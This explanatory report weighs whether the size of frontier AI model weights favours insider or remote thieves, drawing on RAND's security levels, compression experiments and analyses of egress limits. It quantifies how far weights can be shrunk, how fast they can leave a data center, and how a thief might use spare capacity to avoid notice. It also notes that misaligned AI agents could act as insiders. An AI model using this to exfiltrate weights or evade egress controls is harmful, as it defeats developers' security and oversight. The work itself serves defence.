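# Whether the size of frontier model weights favors insider or remote theft

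## What are model weights, and who counts as an insider?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model uses them to calculate its answer to a question, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that trained it. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. A list of passwords or a company's source code takes up a tiny fraction of that.

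Some people who work on AI security find the size of model weights reassuring, because such a large file should be hard to steal over a network. A thief who works for the company, or who can get at its machines, may therefore have an advantage over a hacker abroad. Whether that is right depends partly on where the copies are stored and who counts as an insider.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report focuses on weights because the computing power, training data and engineering techniques that make a model expensive all go into producing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a model costs far less, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens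 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also need the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but that is a much smaller secret known to many more people, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

Theft also removes the developer's controls. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author points out that a company cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and that a thief can train away the model's refusals. A stolen research idea is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to build a model from it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*).

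In the interview, Rodriguez objected that a stolen model will soon be out of date. Nevo granted that this matters for economic competition between countries, though a theft might still be worth years of progress. Someone who wants a model for one terrible act will not care that a better one has come out since. The size of the weights mostly helps the defender by delaying theft, and delay protects only against thieves for whom the model loses value as it ages.

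All of this concerns closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

### Where the copies sit

A developer keeps more than one copy of the weights. RAND's report covers five settings: training, research on finished models, the developer's own internal use, the public service that customers use over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organization runs the model. If a developer rents its machines from a cloud company, the weights are also stored in a building run by another company's staff.

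The public service depends on inference servers, the machines that hold the weights and run the model to answer users. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in memory, describes these machines as a steady target because the software loads the weights into the memory of the graphics chips when the service starts and keeps them there for as long as it runs. An inference server also has to send data out all day to answer users.

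Weights may also be in backups, checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), and copies that researchers made for brief use and forgot. A narrow, closely monitored link out of the data center doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack route, with examples from outside AI. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million people. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that some AI researchers still had weights on their laptops, though the practice would probably become less common.

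### Three positions

A **remote attacker** has no authorized access and breaks in over a network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest version of this attacker, who has already taken over the server and can read the weights. This attacker cannot plug in a USB drive, so they must send everything out over the server's own connection.

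An **insider with digital access** has permission to use systems that store, run or copy the weights. A definition quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) covers anyone who uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. It therefore includes staff who mean no harm but make mistakes, and RAND notes that much insider risk comes from them. These staff are unlikely to take a terabyte of data by accident, but their mistakes do help remote attackers get in.

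*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* extends the word "insider" to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Thiergart does the same. An AI agent working on a developer's network would have permissions, much like an employee with digital access, but it could not physically carry a drive.

An **insider with physical access** is allowed near the hardware. This could be a technician who replaces failed parts, a guard or a cleaner, and they may work for the developer, a cloud company or a contractor. They may have no login. RAND stresses that their work need not involve computers, since staff from any service count if they can enter the room.

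Working in the building is not enough to put someone in either insider position, because access to the offices and access to the weights are controlled separately. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that this person had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

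### How the positions overlap

Most of a company's systems can't distinguish a hacker who has an employee's password from the employee. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited out-of-date media software on an employee's home computer, recorded what the employee typed, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. RAND therefore treats defenses against insiders as defenses against impostors too. But such an impostor gains only the employee's digital permissions, not physical access to the server room, so they still have to move the data over a network.

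Outsiders can also start a theft by recruiting an insider. RAND describes states and criminals who bribe or threaten staff, or who train a promising candidate and wait for the company to hire them. The recruiter can lie about who is asking and why, which makes the approach safer for the recruiter and easier for the employee to accept. When a state recruits an employee, the state supplies money and planning and the employee supplies access, so it is hard to say whether the theft is an insider's or an outsider's.

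Nevo offered the interviewers some arithmetic on how many people a company can trust. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that all 50 stay honest is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

so the chance of at least one thief is nearly two in three. With ten such employees it falls to about 18 percent. The result leans heavily on the 98 percent, which is an illustration and not a measurement. At 99.9 percent the chance of a thief among 50 is only about 5 percent. The sum also treats employees as independent of one another, and it counts anyone willing to steal as someone who succeeds. If size gets in an insider's way, it does so between the willingness and the success.

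### RAND's study of attackers

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so before. Six were government national security staff, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. From these interviews and the published literature, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen credentials, supply chain attacks, physical access and the recruitment of staff. The team listed a vector if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

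The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which are shortened here.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
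| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND groups a disgruntled researcher with a criminal syndicate at SL3 because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. The grouping doesn't show which of the two is more likely to steal the weights.

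RAND reports that its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. It also calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, a level whose defenses do not address them. This is good evidence that insiders matter, but much weaker evidence that they matter more than hackers. The experts gave similar answers about the feasibility of ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access and the recruitment of staff, which many insider thefts would depend on.

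Outsiders estimate that the leading companies are near the middle of the scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. If so, they are defending against criminals and their own staff but cannot yet defend against states. Also in May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described new protections for weights against attackers other than states. They included caps on outbound data, which take advantage of the weights' large size, and two-party authorization, which requires a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

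### The argument from size

Written out, the argument that size favors insiders runs as follows.

1. Weights are very large.
2. Large transfers over a network are slow or conspicuous.
3. Insiders can avoid the network, or can use transfers that they have authorization to make.
4. Therefore size favors insiders.

RAND's study assumes the first two steps: frontier models are large and growing, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put size first among the defender's advantages. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Anthropic says that its caps on outbound traffic use the size of the weights "to create a security advantage". A cap on network traffic does not cover data that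 someone carries out on a storage device.

Whether weights are "very large" for the purposes of theft depends on their effective size, the smallest amount of data from which a thief could rebuild a useful model. Brown and colleagues shrank a small open model sixteenfold with little loss. If that carries over to frontier models, a thief would need to move much less data than the stored file contains.

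The claim that transfers would be slow or conspicuous depends on how tightly a developer can limit outbound traffic without disrupting service to its customers, and on how soon anyone would notice a theft in progress. Noticing may not be enough to prevent the loss. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak could finish before anyone had time to respond to an alarm.

The claim about insiders has the least research behind it. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who is not physically present, and Rinberg and colleagues set aside both hardware theft and uploads through a developer's laptop. Both papers therefore measure how much size hinders a remote attacker, and neither tests whether insiders get around that obstacle. The claim also covers two quite different kinds of insider. A technician may be able to bypass the network altogether, in which case the chance of success depends on what a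 person can physically carry past a guard. A researcher with a login often cannot bypass it and has to rely on a large copy looking like ordinary work, so the researcher's chances depend on the rules about who may copy weights and how.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about relative difficulty. Suppose remote and insider attempts would otherwise be equally likely to succeed, but size cuts the remote attacker's chance to a tenth of what it was and the insider's to a half. An insider's attempt is then five times as likely to succeed, but if remote attackers make a hundred attempts for every one by an insider, most thefts still happen over the network. The only evidence of how often each kind of thief tries is the record of past thefts, which includes only the attempts that somebody discovered and made public.

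## How much data does a thief need to take?

The size of a weight file depends on the number of parameters, which is another word for the individual weights, and on the precision, the number of bits that the developer uses to store each one. A byte holds eight bits, so

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Developers have mostly trained at 16 bits and then rounded the parameters to 8 or 4, because the rounded model needs fewer chips to run.

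### How large current models are

Anyone can check the file size of a model whose developer has published the weights. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) gives 595 GB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter, for Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with one trillion parameters. Both are nominally 4-bit models. The extra bits come from scaling factors stored with the rounded numbers, and probably from parts of the model that the developer left at higher precision.

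The formula is needed when only the parameter count is known. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish a model's parameter count or numerical precision. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" when describing the company's caps on outbound traffic, but it doesn't specify a model or a precision. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from his company xAI, have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. For GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, an outside estimate.

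| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 595 GB | Published file |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | Published file |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 0.5 to 2 TB | Calculated for 4 to 16 bits |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 TB | Estimate: outsiders' parameter count, 16 bits |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 1.5 to 6 TB | Estimate: Musk's count, 4 to 16 bits |
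| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | 3 to 12 TB | Estimate: Musk's count, 4 to 16 bits |
| Anthropic's models | Undisclosed | "Multi-terabyte" | Company's own description |

### What a thief can leave behind

A thief doesn't need everything a developer stores. A training checkpoint is several times larger than the finished weights because the training software saves extra numbers for every parameter so that it can resume after a crash. With Adam, the most common family of training methods, these are two running averages of recent adjustments and usually a more precise copy of the parameter. If the developer stores all three at 32 bits and the working copy at 16, each parameter takes up 14 bytes instead of 2, and a trillion-parameter checkpoint is 14 TB. A thief needs only the 2 TB of working weights to run the model, or even to train it further on new data.

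The next saving comes from the structure of the models. Most of the largest ones are mixtures of experts, in which the developer divides much of the network into blocks called experts and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the router picks 16 of 896 experts per token, so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4 percent, are active at any moment. A thief could not take only that fraction, because the router's choice changes from token to token and whoever runs the model has to keep all the experts available.

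A thief could still drop some of the experts. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of cutting the experts in Kimi K2.5 to roughly half their 4-bit size. They wanted to make the model cheaper to run, but the results apply equally to a stolen copy. Deleting half of the experts and keeping the rest at 4 bits preserved 98 percent of the model's average score on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Their own method sets half of the expert weights to zero and rounds the rest, which takes 2.75 bits per expert weight, and it preserved 96 percent. Rounding every expert weight to about 2 bits preserved 94 percent. By rough calculation, the resulting files would be 300 to 400 GB, compared with 595 GB for the original.

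The damage was worse on hard problems. Lee and colleagues' version of the model scored 84.7 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the original scored 95.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 89.5 to 76.5, while on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, it barely fell. The choice of method mattered even more. Another technique that used the same file format and number of bits scored 7 percent on the AIME, because in 88 percent of attempts the model produced rambling text until it hit the length limit. The number of bits therefore doesn't show whether a stolen copy would be useful.

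Rounding can go further than this. *GSQ* (2026) rounded two Llama models to 1.58 bits per weight, which leaves each weight three possible values, and reports better results than older methods of the same simple type achieved at 2 bits. *ProQuant* (2026) rounded two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, to an average of 1.5 bits per expert weight. They averaged 67.3 and 60.9 across six tests, while an uncompressed model in the same comparison averaged 80.9. Here too, scores fell first on the harder material. With one rival method at 2.5 bits, the score on grade-school arithmetic fell from 96 to 94, but the score on MATH-500 fell from 95 to 52.

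RAND anticipated much of this in 2024, when it advised developers on how fast data should be able to leave a secure environment where researchers work with the weights. It told them to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, and that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to be dangerous. Because someone would probably find other ways to shrink the model, RAND advised treating its effective size as at most a tenth of its size in memory.

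RAND offered the tenfold discount as a safety margin, and how cautious it is depends on how many bits per weight the model already uses. For a model held in memory at 16 bits per weight, a tenth of the size is 1.6 bits, about the level *GSQ* and *ProQuant* worked at in 2026. Kimi K3 already uses only about 4.5 bits. A tenth of its 1.56 TB is 156 GB, or 0.45 bits per weight, far below the level at which Lee and colleagues saw a trillion-parameter model lose a tenth of its score on hard reasoning. A developer setting limits may want that much margin anyway, but 156 GB is a poor estimate of what a thief would need today.

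### Rebuilding a damaged copy

These methods have to produce a compressed model that is quick to use, because a company that serves customers runs it on every request. A thief has to unpack the stolen copy only once, and can take weeks and use a lot of computing power to do it. Brown and colleagues relied on this difference in their experiments. They compressed models so far that the models worked badly, then repaired them with further training on ordinary text.

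They tried this on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). They compared the results with those of AQLM, a leading compression method that does not rely on such repair. They tested each compressed model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, and measured its loss on web text, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

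| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU, compressed and repaired | MMLU, AQLM | Web-text loss, compressed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Original | 56.5 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 70.5 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 |

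Brown and colleagues stress their result for the small model at 1.15 bits per weight, which lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, while AQLM's version did no better than guessing. They call this sixteenfold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about fourteenfold. They also ran the same repair training on a model with random weights, and its score stayed at 25.6 percent, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights, not the repair data.

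The same model's loss on web text, however, rose by 0.41, which means that the probability it typically gives to the correct next token fell by about a third. A multiple-choice exam can miss this kind of damage because the model only has to rank four answers, not write one.

The larger model did much worse. It lost 5 points at 3 bits and 22 points at 1.5 bits, the latter being about half of its margin over guessing. At 1.5 bits, it scored below the small model at 1.15 bits, whose file is far smaller. At 3.01 and 2.26 bits, the resource-intensive repair gave Qwen2-7B almost no advantage over AQLM.

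The most likely reason is that Brown and colleagues gave the larger model much less repair training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on a billion tokens and Qwen2-7B on 50 million, nearly a hundred times fewer per parameter. With a billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model might have recovered as well as the small one did. For now, the result that favors thieves rests on one very small model.

Brown and colleagues describe 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The most compressed copy in these tests, at 0.58 bits, was about 28 times smaller than the original and lost 8 points. In a separate model of how long a theft would take, Brown and colleagues assume a 32-fold reduction, which is larger than any in the table.

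Another attempted defense was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This made compression 3 to 10 percent harder, and the effect was noisy. That helps a developer little if compression lets a thief take a tenth as much data.

### Whether the result carries over to frontier models

Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per weight. That would make it 160 times smaller than the original, so the whole model would fit in less than 1 GB. But they did not run full evaluations of the Llama models. They based the figure on the error in the weights, meaning the average squared difference between the original and compressed values.

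Information theory gives some idea of how surprising this would be. Suppose the weights behaved like independent draws from a bell curve. Then no method that uses $b$ bits per weight could get the error below

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the weights}} = 2^{-2b}.$$

At 4 bits per weight, the unavoidable error is 0.4 percent of the variance. At 1.15 bits it is 20 percent, which helps explain why Qwen2-1.5B needed repair. At 0.1 bits it is 87 percent, and the compressed numbers would barely resemble the originals. Real weights have some pattern, so a good method can beat this limit, but Llama-3-70B would have to be extraordinarily repetitive to survive compression to 0.1 bits nearly intact.

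The squared difference may be small simply because individual weights tend to be smaller in larger models. It isn't scaled to the size of the weights, so it would look small even if the compression had wrecked the model. The 160-fold figure shouldn't go into estimates of effective size until someone runs the compressed Llama-3-70B on real tasks.

The broader idea that larger models are easier to compress has better support. Lee and colleagues applied their method to three models and measured the models' behavior rather than the error in their weights. The 30-billion-parameter model kept 89 percent of its average score, the 397-billion-parameter model kept 94 percent, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, kept 96 percent. The comparison somewhat favors Kimi K2.5 because it started as a 4-bit model, while the other two started at 16 bits. The models also come from different generations,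 so size is not the only difference between them.

It is harder to say whether repair would work at this scale. The billion tokens that restored Qwen2-1.5B were about 0.014 percent of its original training data. The same share of a $200 million training run would cost less than $30,000, so the price of computing need not stop a thief, but the amount of hardware required might. By the checkpoint arithmetic above, retraining all of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes about 39 TB of fast memory, or well over a hundred of the largest AI chips working together. A state or a large company can get that many chips. A criminal group would find it much harder, though it could save memory by retraining only part of the model.

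The repair data may be a bigger problem than the hardware. Brown and colleagues used general text and a standard set of instructions and answers, which suited a small chat model from 2024. Newer models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model practice tasks and rewards success. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more of this training, in hundreds of fields, according to a Chinese news report (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). If compression destroyed skills learned this way, ordinary text would not restore them. A thief would need the developer's practice tasks or good substitutes. The steep losses on competition mathematics in the 2026 experiments suggest that these skills are among the first lost, though none of those experiments included repair on Brown and colleagues' scale.

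A remote attacker also has to compress the weights on the victim's own machines before sending them out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the resources this step requires and that a defender could notice it. An insider who carries the weights out on a drive can compress them later or not at all. Effective size therefore matters most to remote attackers, who have the least freedom to compress the weights.

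How much performance a thief can lose by compressing a stolen model depends on how good the free models are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, 问舟 gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 65.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.4 percent. For that kind of work, a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 that lost even one point in compression would be worse than a model anyone can download. Closed models keep a lead elsewhere, but a thief who wants that lead has to limit compression enough to preserve it. In a ranking based on real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall.

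The evidence that a model the size of Kimi K3 would still work well gets weaker as its file gets smaller. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 5.6 TB, and the published file is 1.56 TB. At 2.25 bits it would take up about 800 GB, and Lee and colleagues' tests of a trillion-parameter model suggest that it would still be good at most things. At 1.15 bits it would take up about 400 GB, but the evidence that it would still work comes from one experiment with a model almost two thousand times smaller. At 0.1 bits it would take up 35 GB, and the only evidence that it would work at all is the weight error of Llama-3-70B. A thief who wants a frontier model of this size that works well should therefore expect to move several hundred gigabytes, probably closer to 800 than to 400.

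## Can limits on outbound traffic make remote theft too slow?

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. It takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Some homes have 1-gigabit connections, and large data centers have many 100-gigabit connections. The times for copies of Kimi K3 would be as follows.

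| Copy of Kimi K3 | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB (1.15 bits per weight) | 53 minutes | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 800 GB (2.25 bits per weight) | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 64 seconds |
| 1.56 TB (published file) | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5.6 TB (16 bits per weight) | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

These are the best cases for a thief. In practice, the thief would have to share the connection with customers and would need a machine at the other end that could store the data as fast as it arrived. But even at a tenth of the speed, 800 GB would leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under two hours, so size alone gives little protection. A thief with an open connection wouldn't need to compress the model, because that would mean damaging it and then spending weeks on repairs to save ten minutes.

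### What a limit guarantees

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network, server or data center in a given time, so a thief needs longer to steal each gigabyte. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed such limits for protecting weights in 2024. He also proposed compressing customers' text so that the limits could be tighter. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* cites both his proposal and Anthropic's later use of the idea.

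A developer can put every machine that holds the weights behind a connection that limits how much data can leave. Every byte counts toward that limit, even if a thief encrypts the weights, disguises them as answers to customers or sends them in small pieces over several weeks.

Let $E$ be the amount of data that may leave per day and $S$ the effective size of the model, the least a thief has to take. After $t$ days, at most $Et$ has left. The theft can't be complete until $Et$ reaches $S$, so the minimum time is

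$$t_{\min} = \frac{S}{E}.$$

With a limit of 100 GB a day, copying out 800 GB of weights takes at least eight days. Halving the size of the copy would cut that minimum to four.

The developer can't make $E$ as small as it likes, because the answers to customers leave through the same connection. If customers need an amount $U$ per day, any limit below $U$ cuts some of them off. The longest delay the developer can guarantee is therefore $S/U$, the effective size of the model divided by the daily traffic. If the effective size is 1 TB and customers need 1 TB per day, the delay is one day.

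A thief who used the whole allowance would leave nothing for customers, and the service would visibly fail. To stay hidden, the thief has to make do with the spare capacity, which lengthens the theft to

$$t_{\text{quiet}} = \frac{S}{E-U}.$$

Suppose that customers need 1 TB of outbound traffic a day and the developer sets the limit at 1.5 TB. A thief could copy out 800 GB of weights in 13 hours by shutting out the customers, or in 38 hours by using only the spare 0.5 TB a day. If the developer tightens the limit to 1.1 TB, the theft takes eight days using only spare capacity, but still only 17 hours if the thief shuts out the customers. Trimming spare capacity therefore greatly slows a thief who needs to hide but has little effect on one who doesn't.

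A limit in bits per second has to accommodate the busiest minute of the week, so most of the allowed capacity is unused at four in the morning. A developer could also cap total daily traffic to limit use of this spare capacity, but it would then have to decide what happens to customers on a day when demand is unexpectedly high.

The guarantee also depends on where the limit is enforced. If software on the inference server enforces it, an attacker who has taken over the server can switch it off. A separate device is better, and a physical constraint is better still. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware with critical security functions at SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading state groups. It therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit at that level, for example cables that can carry only a small amount of data.

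### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced caps on outbound data from the computing environments where it keeps its model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy outbound traffic. The caps therefore slow a theft down and make a fast one easier to detect.

Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the company's limits on outbound traffic as "preliminary" and "experimental", whereas many of its other new controls, more than 100 in all, were standard practice at security-conscious firms. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits "over time" to become low enough to make getting the weights out undetected very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Neither document gives a figure for the limit, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would have taken.

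To set a limit, the company's staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and the company reported that this also made intrusions easier to detect and respond to. It listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general as unfinished work. Exceptions are more serious for an egress limit than for many other controls, because a single unrestricted route out makes $S/E$ meaningless.

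Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and described egress limits as a step toward that. It was still using the limits in February 2026.

### How much text leaves a data center

A limit could delay theft by hours or months, depending on the ratio of model size to customer traffic. The big companies don't publish traffic figures for individual data centers, but a rough estimate is possible. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, counting both input and output. Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, suggests that about a tenth of tokens are output, which would be 100 trillion a month for Google. At 2 bytes per token, that comes to 200 TB a month, or nearly 7 TB a day. If ten data centers shared the work equally, which is a guess,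 each sent out about 700 GB a day.

Google's monthly token total had roughly doubled in the two months before July. Eight more months at that pace would have multiplied it by 16, to about 11 TB per data center per day by March 2026. OpenAI's figures imply a smaller volume. Excluding ChatGPT, its service for software developers handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or 1.7 TB of output a day across all sites under the same assumptions.

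A reasonable range for early 2026 is 1 to 10 TB of outbound text per data center per day. The largest models were also about 1 to 10 TB. If a model is as large as a day's traffic, the longest guaranteed delay is one day. Across the two ranges, that delay varies from 2.4 hours to ten days, and a thief who compresses the model would need less time.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. Plain text takes closer to 4 bytes per token than 2, and the messages that carry it add some extra data. On the other hand, models now produce long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can keep many of those tokens inside the data center even though they count as output.

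Splitting the service across more sites helps the defender, because the traffic divides but the model doesn't. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the weights and serves only a fraction of the customers, so the developer can set a lower limit at each one. With $n$ equal sites, of which the thief has broken into $k$, the longest guaranteed delay becomes

$$t_{\min} = \frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{S}{U},$$

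where $U$ is now the traffic of all sites together. With ten sites and one break-in, the delay is ten times as long as it would be with a single site. A thief who gets into all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each, and the advantage disappears.

The same reasoning applies within a data center, because RAND allows the protected zone to be anything from the whole data center to a single device. Suppose a group of machines running one copy of a model produces 10,000 tokens per second. At 2 bytes per token, that is 1.7 GB a day. If the developer capped the group's outbound traffic at that rate, stealing an 800 GB copy of the weights would take well over a year. But a data center's inference servers mostly run the same software, so an attacker who knows how to take over one group can probably take over hundreds and send part of the weights out through each. The long delay therefore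 holds only if something else isolates the groups from each other.

Images and video push the ratio the other way. A 1-megabyte picture is as large as half a million tokens of text at 2 bytes each, so a service that sends a million pictures a day needs another terabyte of egress a day. A minute of video at 5 megabits per second takes 37.5 megabytes. If a separate model makes the pictures, the developer can run it behind its own connection and keep the tight limit for the language model, but this isn't possible if one model produces both text and pictures.

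Growth in use also hurts the defender, because traffic can grow faster than model weights. At Google's mid-2025 pace, traffic would have increased 64-fold in a year, while Grok 5 was to have twice as many parameters as Grok 4. Companies build new data centers as demand grows, which holds down the traffic at each one, but they would have to build them very fast to keep the ratio of traffic to weight size from rising.

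### Making the text smaller

If the limit can't go below $U$, the developer can try to lower $U$ without turning customers away. One way is to compress the text it sends them, since text compresses much better than weights do. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues measured how far text written by language models can be compressed.

Their first method is lossless. The sender and the receiver both run the same small open model to predict each next token. The sender then encodes the real token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the small model gave it. A token with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 percent takes nearly seven. An uncompressed token takes about 17 bits. Since that is just over 2 bytes, the resulting compression ratios apply directly to the traffic estimates above.

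Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress the text of real conversations between people and chatbots to 18% of its original size. They then trained add-ons to the model for particular topics, such as code or role-play. The right add-on reduced the text to 9% of its original size, or 10% when a program had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone. A second collection of conversations gave similar results.

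The next method changes the text by having the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as it can while keeping enough for a reader to infer the right result. On competition mathematics, this gave a compression ratio of 0.039, or 0.034 when the model wrote ten short versions and kept the one that compressed best. Rinberg and colleagues found little loss of accuracy from choosing the most compressible version, but they didn't measure whether the short answers were as clear or useful to a person.

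The last method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected zone drafts a solution to the problem, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its draft. The large model answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises the draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because an identical copy of the small model can generate them inside the zone. Sending ten bits instead of a full answer gives ratios from 0.0006 to 0.004.

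The table shows the effect of these ratios on a data center that sends out 1 TB of text a day, if the developer set the limit exactly at the volume of that traffic after compression. It covers one thief who takes the 800 GB version of Kimi K3 and another who takes a 175 GB version, a size based on Brown and colleagues' untested assumption of a 32-fold reduction from 16 bits.

| Treatment of the text | Ratio | Traffic per day | Minimum time, 800 GB copy | Minimum time, 175 GB copy |
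|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 TB | 19 hours | 4 hours |
| Small open model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 4.4 days | 1 day |
| Small model with topic add-on | 0.10 | 100 GB | 8 days | 1.8 days |
| Short rewrite | 0.039 | 39 GB | 3 weeks | 4.5 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 0.6 to 4 GB | 7 months to 3.7 years | 6 weeks to 10 months |

The experiments fell far short of the ideal in the last row. The small model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku and the large one was Claude Opus. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, ten answers from Opus let Haiku fix between 7 and 72 percent of its mistakes, depending on the test. The 72 percent figure comes from a set of only 12 problems.

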